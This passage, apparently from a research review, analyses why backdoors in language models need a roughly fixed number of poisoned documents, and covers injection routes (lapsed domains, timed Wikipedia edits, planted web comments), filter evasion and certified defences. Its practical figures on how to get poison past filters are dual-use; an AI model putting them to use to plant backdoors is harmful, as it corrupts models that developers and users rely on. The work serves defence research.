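The last two terms penalise changes from the original model. The task takes up most of the prompt and the name is a small detail, so attributing the trait to the name requires changing the model's parameters more. The penalty c is therefore much larger than a.

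Take m = 100, a = 1 and c = 20. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$100(1-t-g)=(k+1)\,t=20\,g.$$

Without clean examples, t is 20 times g, and the model learns to associate almost all of the trait with the task. Clean examples show the task without the trait, so this association increases the training loss on them.

| Clean examples k | Attributed to the task (t) | Attributed to the trigger (g) |
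|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 19 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 199 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 1,999 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

The test questions mention Michael but don't ask for numbers, so only g affects the answers. Without clean data, the model fits the poisoned examples almost perfectly, but what it has learned doesn't show up in these answers, where the attacker needs it.

The general solution is

$$g=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{m}+\dfrac{c}{a+qk}},$$

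where q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for an exact match. When q is 0, clean data has no effect. When there is an unlimited supply of matching clean data, g approaches 1/(1 + c/m), which depends on the poison count and not on the fraction. In the example, that limit is 0.83 for 100 poisoned examples, 0.33 for ten and 0.05 for one. Clean data can't make up for having too little poison. In the German experiment with 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones.

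The formula also predicts a peak when the size of the training set is fixed, because replacing poison with clean data helps the attack at first but eventually leaves too little poison. The peak is at 50% poison for perfectly matched data and at a lower percentage for less similar data. In the German experiment with 30,000 examples, it was at about 30%.

### Where the explanation fails

Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model, learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned examples with no clean data, although the regression predicts that no amount of poison works alone. The regression also treats all training data as a single batch. When Clarke and colleagues used only 500 poisoned examples and kept adding clean ones, the success rate eventually fell again, once batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With batches of 128, that is a poisoned fraction below about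 0.8%, so the proportion still matters when it is this low.

That limit can't be a general rule, because in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues the backdoor formed even though almost every batch contained no poison. The difference may come from the behaviour, the training method or the strength of the signal in each example. In most of their language-model experiments, Clarke and colleagues trained adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, rather than the whole model, and none of those experiments involved pretraining. The effect also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes. When they trained Gemma with the simplest common optimiser, the model never learned to answer in German.

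Clean data strengthens some kinds of poison but dilutes others. Clarke and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice with no trigger. Without clean data, 19% to 25% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%.

Mixing in clean data stopped working when the poison had a trigger. In one test, the trigger was a system prompt telling the model to be malicious. With the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples as before, 49% to 54% of answers under that prompt were misaligned. The instruction itself may have caused some of this misalignment, but a meaningless tag also worked as a trigger. After training on 6,000 poisoned examples and the same 30,000 clean ones, the model gave misaligned answers 39% to 44% of the time when the tag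 was present and at most 3.6% of the time when it wasn't.

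## Explanations for why more clean data does not dilute a backdoor

There are at least four possible reasons why the required number of poisoned documents stays nearly constant. Clean documents may have little effect on what a model does after the trigger. Learning a backdoor may take a certain number of training steps, however much clean text lies between them. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean data. Neural networks may also build their own detector for the trigger. Several of these could be true at once, but they imply different results when an experimenter changes only one thing.

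### Clean documents barely correct the response to the trigger

Suppose that a model's tendency to produce gibberish is b on every input, plus an extra amount v when the trigger is present. Poisoned documents push b + v towards 1, and clean documents push b towards 0. If clean documents are plentiful, b stays near zero. They never contain the trigger, so v plays no part in the model's predictions on them, and they don't correct it. If each step on a poisoned document closes a fraction γ of the remaining gap, then after m such steps

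$$v = 1-(1-\gamma)^m.$$

With γ = 1%, v is 63% after 100 poisoned documents and 92% after 250. The corpus size n doesn't appear in the formula.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* proves a version of this for linear classifiers. If the attacker puts the trigger in a direction that clean data never uses, a single poisoned example is enough once its strength exceeds 1/√C, where C is the weight of the training errors relative to a penalty on large parameters. The poisoned classifier then gives the same answers on clean inputs as one trained without the poison. If clean data overlaps with the trigger's direction, the strength that the theorem requires grows with the number of clean examples. For C = 1, inputs of length 1 and an overlap of up to 1%, the required strength is about 10 with 1,000 clean examples and about 1,000 with 100,000.

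Even for an unused direction, the result depends on summing the training errors. Averaging them instead, with the penalty unchanged, in effect divides C by n. The required strength then grows as √n, because the penalty shrinks the trigger's weight even though the clean data doesn't.

The same thing can happen during ordinary training. Suppose that each clean step shrinks v by a small fraction δ, and that there are s clean steps between one poisoned step and the next. Gains and losses balance at about

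$$v=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+s\,\delta}.$$

With γ = 1% and δ = 0.0001%, v settles at 97% if s is 260 and at 50% if s is 10,000. For a fixed m, s grows in proportion to the corpus. So with even a tiny leak, a fixed count of poisoned examples is enough only up to some corpus size, and the attacker eventually needs a fixed fraction.

The size of the leak can be judged from what happens to a backdoor after the poison stops. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its pretraining, then on clean text for the remaining thousand steps or so. The attack success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in clean training removed about the same amount. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large parameters, is too weak to explain this. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, both typical values, it shrinks a parameter by only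 1% in 1,000 steps. Clean text must therefore affect the triggered response, presumably because the backdoor shares parameters with ordinary behaviour. A single value of δ would make the success rate fall exponentially. The fall may be logarithmic instead because clean training quickly overwrites the part of the backdoor in heavily used parameters and takes much longer to reach the rest.

In fine-tuning, a model can forget most of a backdoor if it trains on enough clean data afterwards. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first, 100,000 clean examples then brought the attack's success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples there had been. Clean data hardly mattered when they shuffled the poison in. If 100 poisoned examples are spread among 100,000 clean ones, only about 1,000 clean examples separate one from the next, so the model relearns the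 backdoor before it has forgotten much.

Backdoors in classifiers can also survive training on clean data. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tested four attacks and found that models fine-tuned on clean data often stayed in a region of parameter space where the backdoor still worked. Fine-tuning only reduced the loss on clean inputs, which did not direct the weights out of that region.

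*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether ordinary training pushes against something a model has learned from a few documents. It studies text that Pythia models can recite word for word, and compares the parameter changes that would improve the prediction of a memorized sequence with the changes that other training data causes. For sequences that occurred more than five times in the corpus, the two increasingly pointed in opposite directions, so other data constantly eroded the memory and repetition had to restore it. For memorized sequences that occurred five times or fewer, the two were unrelated on average, and the memory did not need repetition to restore it.

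The second group behaves like the separate weight v. However, the group contains only sequences that the model memorized, and rare sequences that it failed to memorize were just as free from interference. The memorized sequences differed in that training on them moved the parameters further in the direction that helped to predict them. Eichin and colleagues studied 32 sequences of each kind, none of them backdoors.

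*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) adds that models memorize documents full of rare words the most. A small model trained mostly on English could reproduce a whole Japanese sequence from its first token. Clarke and colleagues also taught a single model five backdoors, each tying a different user name to a different language, as one would expect if every trigger had its own weight.

This explanation would be wrong if, with model size fixed, adding clean documents without the trigger soon led to a proportional increase in the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs. It also predicts that adding clean documents with the trigger would increase that number, because those documents do correct v.

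### A minimum number of poisoned steps

Souly and colleagues proposed that a backdoor requires a minimum number of poisoned steps, because denser batches required more poisoned sequences in total. If only steps mattered, raising the poisoned share of a batch from 10% to 50% would leave the number of steps needed unchanged and multiply the number of poisoned sequences by five. If only sequences mattered, the same increase would cut the steps needed to a fifth. The model needed slightly fewer steps at the higher densities, which is closer to the first prediction.

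One possible reason is how optimisers work. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. As Eichin and colleagues point out, a gradient then has a large effect only if it is large relative to recent ones. If only the trigger uses a parameter, its gradient is zero for hundreds of steps, until a poisoned batch arrives. The division cancels the gradient's size, so the parameter moves equally far whether the batch contains one poisoned document or 500. Clean text also uses most parameters, and for those a batch with more poison has more effect. A real backdoor probably uses both kinds, which would fit the slight fall in the number of steps.

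In pretraining, 250 scattered documents produce about 250 poisoned training steps. In the GPT-3.5 experiments on switching to German, the batch size was one, so each poisoned example took exactly one step. A minimum number of steps would therefore look like a minimum number of documents in these experiments.

The step hypothesis doesn't explain why the clean steps between poisoned ones don't undo the progress toward a backdoor. If the models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters both trained on batches of 4 million tokens, the smaller one would take about 12 steps per poisoned document and the larger one about 260. The backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in both. So the poisoned steps don't have to be close together, and the hypothesis works only if clean steps undo little of the progress.

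The number of poisoned steps needed to teach a backdoor varies between experiments. Pythia learned to switch to German in four steps on fully poisoned batches, while the gibberish backdoor took more than a hundred steps with about one poisoned document per step. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, 500 poisoned examples became less effective as clean data made them rarer than one per batch, although spreading them out can't have reduced the number of steps that included one.

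An experiment could test this idea at realistic densities by planting 250 poisoned documents one to a batch in one run and ten to a batch in another, with everything else the same. If the backdoor depends on the number of training steps that contain poison, the second run should fail because it has only 25 of them. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, both runs should work. Souly and colleagues tested only much higher densities, from about 100 to 500 poisoned sequences in a batch of 1,024.

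### Larger models learn from fewer examples

Model size and clean data increased together in the main pretraining experiments, so their effects may have cancelled out. This kind of cancellation occurs when models memorize test questions.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, planted benchmark questions in the training data of small language models and measured how much better the models did on them than on comparable unseen questions. Four repetitions of each question in a 7-billion-token corpus gave an advantage of 5 percentage points to a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points to one with 1.6 billion. For the 124-million-parameter model, the advantage from 12 repetitions was clear at twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training text but undetectable at 15 times the optimal amount.

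The table shows what happened when they increased both together, following the Chinchilla rule.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Advantage after 4 repetitions | After 12 | After 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 5.9 points | 14.7 points | 54.2 points |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 11.0 | 25.2 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 15.6 | 32.1 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 15.6 | 30.3 | 43.3 |

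With 4 or 12 repetitions, the advantage grew at first and then levelled off, even though the questions made up a shrinking share of the corpus. The fall in the last column is mostly a ceiling effect, because every model answered over 95% of those questions correctly while larger models did better on the unseen ones. The runs with a fixed model size show that clean data does dilute repeated questions, though this table alone might suggest otherwise.

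*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of dilution at a larger scale. The researchers inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data up to 256 times each. With the same number of copies, a model with 8 billion parameters memorized nearly all kinds of text less well when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. By the end of training, a model with 1 billion parameters had forgotten text that appeared only in the first quarter.

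Experiments at a fixed model size suggest that the constant count for backdoors is not just a product of growing models. The count hardly changed when clean data increased a hundredfold in fine-tuning and fourfold in pretraining. For ordinary text, Wei and colleagues saw dilution at a fixed model size with a fivefold increase. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that backdoors with rare triggers are less prone to dilution than ordinary text is.

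A plausible reason backdoors differ from biographies is that millions of other documents affect what a model predicts after a biography's ordinary words, but not after a made-up trigger. The attacker also doesn't need the model to memorize any document. The 250 gibberish documents all contain different random tokens, and the model has to learn only the rule they share.

If larger model size explained the constant count, the count would rise when model size was fixed and clean data increased enough, say from 20 to several hundred tokens per parameter. The leak in the separate-weight model could cause the same rise. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would also have to vary model size with the corpus fixed and check whether larger models need fewer poisoned documents.

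### How many exposures a model needs

Research on memorization suggests that models can learn something from a few copies of a rare but otherwise ordinary text, though exact recall takes more. In Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, a Wikipedia passage became measurably easier to predict with four copies in the training data, but word-for-word recall began to show only at 16. Accuracy on some benchmarks rose after a single copy of the questions. *Position* (2026), a review of research on how models change during training, concludes that true word-for-word memorization takes substantial repetition. Many apparent cases of learning from one exposure involve text that the model could reconstruct from a common template.

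Larger models usually need fewer exposures. Wei and colleagues detected memorization with fewer copies in their 8-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. Forecasting models show a similar pattern. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026), a model with 46 million parameters needed 20 to 40 exposures to a stretch of data, and one with 709 million needed 8 to 10. However, Eichin and colleagues report that their results contradict an earlier finding that larger language models memorize faster, although they agree that larger models forget less.

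In natural text, memorization is hard to separate from a growing understanding of language. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, avoided this problem by training small models on 100,000 sequences of 100 random bits, which contain no pattern to understand. The most common sequences appeared far more often than the rest. They counted a sequence as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly.

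Larger models memorized the sequences sooner. Within a single model, rarer sequences also needed fewer presentations. In the 12-layer models, the number of presentations fell roughly as the 0.7 power of a sequence's frequency rank, so the thousandth most common sequence needed about 1/126 as many as the most common. Rarer sequences reached the threshold later in training, which suggests the model had become better at memorizing by then.

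To check this, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new ones partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after training on them once. The attention layers, which carry information from earlier positions in a text, had apparently learned a general way to identify sequences, so only what the other layers stored had to change.

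This suggests another reason clean data might not dilute poison. If training on any data makes a model quicker to memorize, a longer run could make each poisoned document more effective, even at a fixed model size. But the backdoor experiments don't show this effect. Souly and colleagues' three Pythia checkpoints each needed four poisoned batches, although the last had been trained on four times as much text as the first. Any improvement in memorization may have levelled off before the first checkpoint, which had already been trained on 73 billion tokens. In Llama's fine-tuning, clean examples that came before the poison made the backdoor harder to learn.

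After the switch, the models completely lost the original random sequences, which also shows how much clean training can erase. The new sequences differed from the old ones only in their exact bits, so learning them interfered with the old memories. Clean web pages don't resemble a page containing a nonsense trigger as closely.

### Networks that learn to detect the trigger

In the theory of Seddik and Seddik, the outcome depends on πA² for a linear model and on πA⁴ for one with a squared feature, where A is the trigger's strength and π the poisoned share of one class. The two classes are equally large, so ε is about half of π. The two powers come from how strongly the trained model responds to a triggered input:

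1. A linear model tilts towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πA.
2. A triggered input lies a distance A in that direction, so its score changes in proportion to πA².
3. A model with a squared feature aligned with the trigger gives that feature a weight proportional to πA².
4. The feature's value on a triggered input is about A², so the score changes in proportion to πA⁴.

To keep the same success rate with less poison, the attacker has to strengthen the trigger so that πA² or πA⁴ stays constant. The required strength grows as ε^(−1/2) in the linear model and as ε^(−1/4) in the model with the learned feature. The table gives the strength needed for 90% success, using their formulas for small π and class centres two standard deviations from the boundary.

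| Poisoned share of the class | Linear model | Model with a trigger feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 standard deviations | 5.7 standard deviations |
| 0.05% | 104 | 12 |
| 0.000025% | 4,600 | 81 |

From the first row to the second, the poisoned share falls by a factor of 20, as it would if the poison count stayed fixed and the dataset grew twentyfold. The linear model then needs a trigger 4.5 times as strong, while the model with the learned feature needs one 2.1 times as strong. The learned feature weakens the dependence on dataset size, but the attacker still needs a stronger trigger to offset the extra clean data.

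Souly and colleagues didn't strengthen their trigger as the corpus grew, and with a fixed trigger the required count is proportional to n in both models. If A is 20, the linear model needs about 13,500 poisoned examples in a class of a million, and the model with the learned feature needs 67. In a class of a billion, they need 13.5 million and 67,000. Feature learning reduces the number of poisoned examples needed by a factor of about 200 in this example, at either size.

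The theory also predicts that if a trigger is just strong enough for 90% success, a twentyfold increase in clean data lowers the success rate to about 7%, with or without feature learning. With a much stronger trigger, the success rate would barely change, because it would be close to its maximum before and after the increase. Even then, the smallest number of poisoned examples that works should rise with the size of the corpus, but in the pretraining experiments it stayed between 100 and 250.

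The theory also cannot produce a minimum count such as 250, because it describes a model fitted to unlimited data, in which only the poisoned share is defined. Seddik and Seddik leave training on finite samples to future work.

This explanation has better support as an account of why neural networks are easier to backdoor than linear models. The calculation assumes that the feature points exactly at the trigger. When training chose the direction, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum, and even a small overlap is enough when poison is rare. At π = 0.01%, the squared feature dominates once the overlap exceeds about 10%. The predicted exponents also matched the experiments, but these covered poisoned shares from 1% to 36%, far above those in pretraining, and used artificial data with the same averages and correlations as real images. It is also unclear what strength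 means for a text trigger.

A feature that responds more sharply than a square would further weaken the dependence on clean data. By the same reasoning, a feature that rises as the tenth power would need a trigger only 16% stronger for 20 times as much clean data. In the extreme case, the feature is off for every clean input and on for every triggered one, like the weight v in the first model. The best fit to the data then includes the full backdoor at any poisoned share above zero, and the attacker needs only enough poisoned steps for training to reach that fit.

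## What filters and certified defences can promise against a fixed number

If a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned documents, collecting more clean text does not protect the developer. The attack can still fail if too few of the attacker's documents reach the training data, or if the developer trains in a way that limits what a few hundred documents can do.

### How much of the web an attacker can alter

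*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways for an attacker to get material into large datasets. One exploits image datasets that contain only captions and web addresses, so each user has to download the images. Some of the addresses are on lapsed domains, and anyone who buys one of those domains can serve different images from it. In 2023, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M this way for $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images in the first dataset and 75,000 in the second. When the researchers trained an image model on LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the total, the attack changed the model's label for the targeted picture 60% of the time.

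The second method uses Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and the snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before the program reaches it can get the edit into the snapshot, where a later reversion won't remove it. From the timing of past snapshots and reversions, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of such edits would end up in the snapshot. An attacker who tried every article once would therefore poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The share of its tokens could be quite different, because an edit need not replace the whole article. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%.

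An attacker who needs only a fixed number of documents, such as 250, can stay far below that ceiling. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 pool, or about 6.7 million, so 250 is one in 27,000 of them. At a success rate of 6.5%, getting 250 into the snapshot takes about 3,850 edits. Limits that prevent someone from editing millions of articles in a day may still allow a few thousand edits.

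Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimated that this would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. The attacker would then need five times as many edits.

### From a planted comment to the training data

Most training text comes from the wider web, where no such snapshot procedure exists. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted under a web page ends up in a training corpus:

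1. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.
2. The program that extracts text from a page kept the planted comment 71.9% of the time.
3. The filters used for Olmo 3 kept 5.5% of the resulting documents.

Multiplying these gives 0.13%, so an attacker who picks pages at random needs to try about 190,000 to place 250 documents. But most of the failures are pages without comments, which the attacker can skip. On pages with comments, the chance of success is about 4%, so 250 documents take about 6,300 comments. Fewer than a quarter of these pages allow posting without an account, so the attacker would have to search more pages or register on some sites.

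These figures come from simulations. The researchers put comments into saved copies of pages and tested posting only on private sites, so they didn't measure how many attempts spam protection would block. They also tested only one set of filters. Poisoning through advertisements didn't work, because crawlers don't extract the advertisements' text.

The 250-document threshold may not apply to comments, because Souly and colleagues used documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, while a planted comment has about 50. If the volume of poisoned text matters, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match their experiment, and would have to post over 200,000 to get them. If the number of poisoned training steps matters more, a few hundred comments might be enough.

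Graf and colleagues also trained models on such comments, which praised one company over a competitor and contained no trigger. They set the amount as a share of tokens, but some runs had similar counts of poisoned tokens. A model with 65 million parameters was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference for the favoured company rose by 9.5 percentage points. A model with 709 million parameters was trained on about 284,000, a tenth of the smaller model's share, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. In another pair, the preference rose by 16.0 points in the smaller model, with 600,000 poisoned tokens, and by 11.2 points in the larger, with 520,000. The count predicts these results better than the share does, although model size also varies. Clean instruction training then removed most of the effect in the larger models.

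### Filters that catch most of the poison

If a filter catches a share r of the poisoned documents and the attack needs 250 of them to get past it, the attacker has to plant 250/(1 − r).

| Share of poison caught | Survivors of 10,000 planted | Survivors of 50,000 planted | Planted documents needed for 250 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 100 | 500 | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 50 | 250,000 |

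A filter that catches 99% of planted documents stops an attacker who plants 10,000 but not one who plants 50,000. The last column doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. If the attack instead needed 0.1% of the corpus, the same filter would raise the requirement for a corpus of a billion documents from a million planted documents to about 100 million. For a corpus ten times as large, the attacker would need to plant about a billion.

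The best published detection rates are close to those in the table, but they come from other kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for datasets that pair images with text, caught an average of 98.4% of the poison across 19 poisoned datasets, and at least 90.0% in each. An attacker who could choose the least detectable attack might therefore need to plant only about 2,500 examples, compared with 15,600 at the average rate.

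Other filters do much worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tested three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged quality. Most configurations found none of the poison, although the researchers had set the detectors to flag 2% of the examples, the true poisoned share, which a real developer wouldn't know. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that thousands of poisoned examples got past a classifier trained on the same kinds of poison. A good detection rate against known attacks may not last, since attackers can adapt to the filter, as *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) showed for filters that remove outliers.

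### False positives

*TraceGuard* also removed 5.4% of the clean examples. At that rate, it would remove 209 million clean documents from the 3.87 billion in the Olmo 3 training mix, too many to check by hand. If the mix contained 15,600 poisoned documents, the filter would flag about 13,600 clean documents for each poisoned one it flagged. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, it would have to wrongly flag only about one in 250,000 clean documents.

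A developer can discard everything flagged, and losing one document in twenty does little harm if the losses are spread evenly. It does more harm if the filter mostly removes unusual text, such as text in rare languages. *GradSentry* (2026) adds that a dataset may contain no poison, and that filters that cluster examples may still flag an "abnormal" group for removal.

Exact checks can discard even more harmless data. To stop the attack with lapsed domains, a dataset's publisher can record a digital fingerprint of every image, and users can reject any download that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a dataset from 2018. Of the 2.9 million images still online, 1.8 million no longer matched, usually for harmless reasons such as resizing. The method can't be used on the web as a whole, because there is no trusted original to compare with.

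### Filters that developers already use

Developers already discard much of the data they collect, but they filter for quality rather than poison. The Olmo 3 filters kept 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments. The filters score each page as a whole, and a short comment changes it little. They still reduced the number of poisoned documents by a factor of 18, because they discarded most pages of both kinds.

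Under the fixed-fraction hypothesis, a filter that removes clean and poisoned documents at nearly the same rate would hardly help, because it leaves the poisoned fraction ε almost unchanged. If the count matters instead, even discarding documents at random is a defence. A developer who discards 90% of the corpus at random gets the same protection as from a filter that catches 90% of the poison, but also loses 90% of the clean data.

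A filter can raise the poisoned fraction of a corpus while lowering the poison count. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested a widely used quality classifier on text from Poison Fountain, a project that supplies corrupted text for AI crawlers to collect. The classifier kept 42.6% of this text but only 11.2% of ordinary English pages. In a corpus with a small amount of such text, the filter would multiply the poisoned fraction by nearly four while cutting the poison count by more than half. In the same study, the survival rates of poison from earlier research, including the SUDO attack, differed from those of clean counterparts by at most 6.4 percentage points.

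Removing duplicates helps against an attacker who posts one text many times, since 250 identical documents become one. It does little against varied text, which a language model can easily write. Hu and colleagues combined 20 technical domains, 500 topics in each and 50 writing styles, enough for 500,000 different documents. In Graf and colleagues' tests, removing duplicate documents did not affect the poison's survival, presumably because each comment was on a different page. If the clean data contains many duplicates and the poison contains none, this step raises ε while leaving m unchanged.

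Rewriting may be more effective. Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages into better prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this, random characters planted to teach a gibberish backdoor survived in 1.2% of documents. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant about 21,000 documents for 250 to survive. The trigger for a backdoor meant to elicit harmful answers survived in 6.7% of documents. Claims written in ordinary language survived in 65.3%, so an attacker might do better with a trigger and a payload that look natural. The poison that Hu and colleagues wrote as free-form prose also avoids the chat markers that a simple filter could search for.

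A developer can also block one source of poison without having to detect it. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments from pages before training, which would stop their attack however well the comments were written.

### A guarantee for a given fraction

Detection rates describe the attacks that somebody has tried. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated budget. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a developer with n clean examples and an attacker who adds εn poisoned ones. The developer discards every example outside an allowed region F, such as those too far from the centre of their class, and trains on the rest. For a model with parameters θ, let L(θ) be its average loss on the clean training data and ℓ(θ; z) its loss on an example z. Then the worst average loss an attacker can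 cause on ordinary test inputs is approximately at most

$$\min_\theta\left[L(\theta)+\varepsilon\max_{z\in F}\ell(\theta;z)\right].$$

The second term is the poisoned fraction times the largest loss on any example that could pass the filter. Suppose the model that minimises the sum has an average clean loss of 0.20 and a loss of at most 5 on every allowed example. With 3% poison, the bound is 0.20 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.35. With 250 poisoned examples and a billion clean ones, the second term is about a millionth. The bound assumes that training and test losses are close and that the filter removes little useful clean data.

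How much a filter protects depends on the dataset. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error of at most 7% even with 30% poison, if the filter knew the true class centres. When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40%. For film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even when the filter knew the true centres. Text has many irrelevant features, which an attacker can use without making the poisoned examples look unusual.

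Like the older learning theorems, the bound concerns average loss, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### A guarantee for a given count

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) certify individual predictions against up to a certain number of poisoned examples. Their method (DPA) takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, as Gao and colleagues' learner does. It assigns each example to one of k parts using only that example's content, so an added example can change at most one model's vote.

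Suppose that 11 models label a message, and eight vote "spam" and three vote "legitimate". In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one "spam" vote into a "legitimate" one:

| Poisoned examples | Votes for "spam" | Votes for "legitimate" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | Spam |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | Spam |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | Spam |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | Legitimate |

The label is certified against two poisoned examples. In general, if the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the certificate is (v₁ − v₂)/2, rounded down. It is one less if v₁ − v₂ is even and a tie would go to the runner-up. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may land in a different part.

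The proof doesn't depend on n or ε, and it doesn't need a clean dataset. A developer can count the votes of models trained on possibly poisoned data and conclude that removing up to the certified number of examples wouldn't change the answer. The proof also applies to any input, including one with a trigger, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided that the trigger doesn't affect models trained on clean data. With 1,000 models, 250 poisoned documents can backdoor at most 250 models, and the other 750 can outvote them.

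The certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so stronger guarantees need more models, each trained on less data. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi used 3,000 models with about 20 images each. A single model was right 49% of the time, but the vote was right 93% of the time. For half the test images, the vote was correct and certified against at least 509 changes. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 photographs, 50 models gave a median certificate of nine changes and an accuracy of 70%. With 250 models, the median certificate fell to five and the accuracy to 56%, because the models had too little data to agree on the right answer.

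Later versions give better certificates. For instance, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, according to a fixed plan.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Suppose a model needs s clean examples to answer a question reliably. A developer with n examples can then train n/s such models and let them vote, so the number of poisoned examples the developer can tolerate is roughly proportional to n/s. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that if s is the number of examples the most data-efficient learner needs, no defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They assume an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can both add and remove examples.

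The reasoning is that when one example in s is poisoned, a sample of s examples contains one poisoned example on average. They proved the conjecture for several simple problems, including one in which the learner has to memorise labels for unrelated inputs. With 1,000 equally common inputs, it takes on the order of 1,000 examples for a given input to turn up. A dataset of a million examples contains about 1,000 copies of that input, and the attacker has to corrupt a constant share of them. In a dataset of a billion, the attacker has to corrupt a thousand times as many copies.

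This more precise threshold fits the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that voting can defeat an attacker whose count grows more slowly than the dataset. It also implies that voting defends better when its models can learn from fewer examples. Wang, Levine and Feizi helped models do this by altering training images in more varied ways, which doubled DPA's certified count on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs at similar accuracy.

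The conjecture applies to one test input at a time, and the attacker may choose different poison for each. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture therefore overestimates the harm untargeted attacks can do, since they have to cause errors on many inputs with the same poison.

### Does the conjecture conflict with the 250 documents?

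Under the conjecture, the tolerable count grows with n, while in experiments 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models at every corpus size tested. The corpora for Chinchilla-optimal models held from about 8 million to 173 million documents of ordinary length. If a model needed a million documents to learn to respond sensibly to a triggered prompt, n/s would rise from 8 to 173, and 250 would exceed it at every size. If 10,000 were enough, n/s would rise from 800 to 17,300, and a good defence could probably withstand 250 poisoned documents.

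Neither case contradicts the experiments, because the conjecture concerns the best possible defence, while Souly and colleagues used ordinary training. Refuting the conjecture's claim of growth would require showing that a fixed number of documents defeats every defence as n grows. DPA already rules that out for a task with a fixed s.

For a backdoor, s is harder to interpret. If a model can learn the right response to a trigger only from clean documents that contain it, and a share p of all clean documents do, then s is about 1/p. The tolerable count is then about np, the number of clean documents with the trigger, which matches the prediction from conditional contamination. For a made-up string, p is zero, so s would be infinite and no defence could tolerate any poison. But models trained on clean text usually ignore a meaningless string they have never seen, so s must be finite, though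 nobody has measured it.

The tolerable count also depends on how good the answers must be. Under the conjecture, it grows with n only if the task stays the same. If a developer wants answers as good as the whole corpus can provide, s is close to n, so n/s stays close to one however large the corpus becomes.

### Certificates for language models

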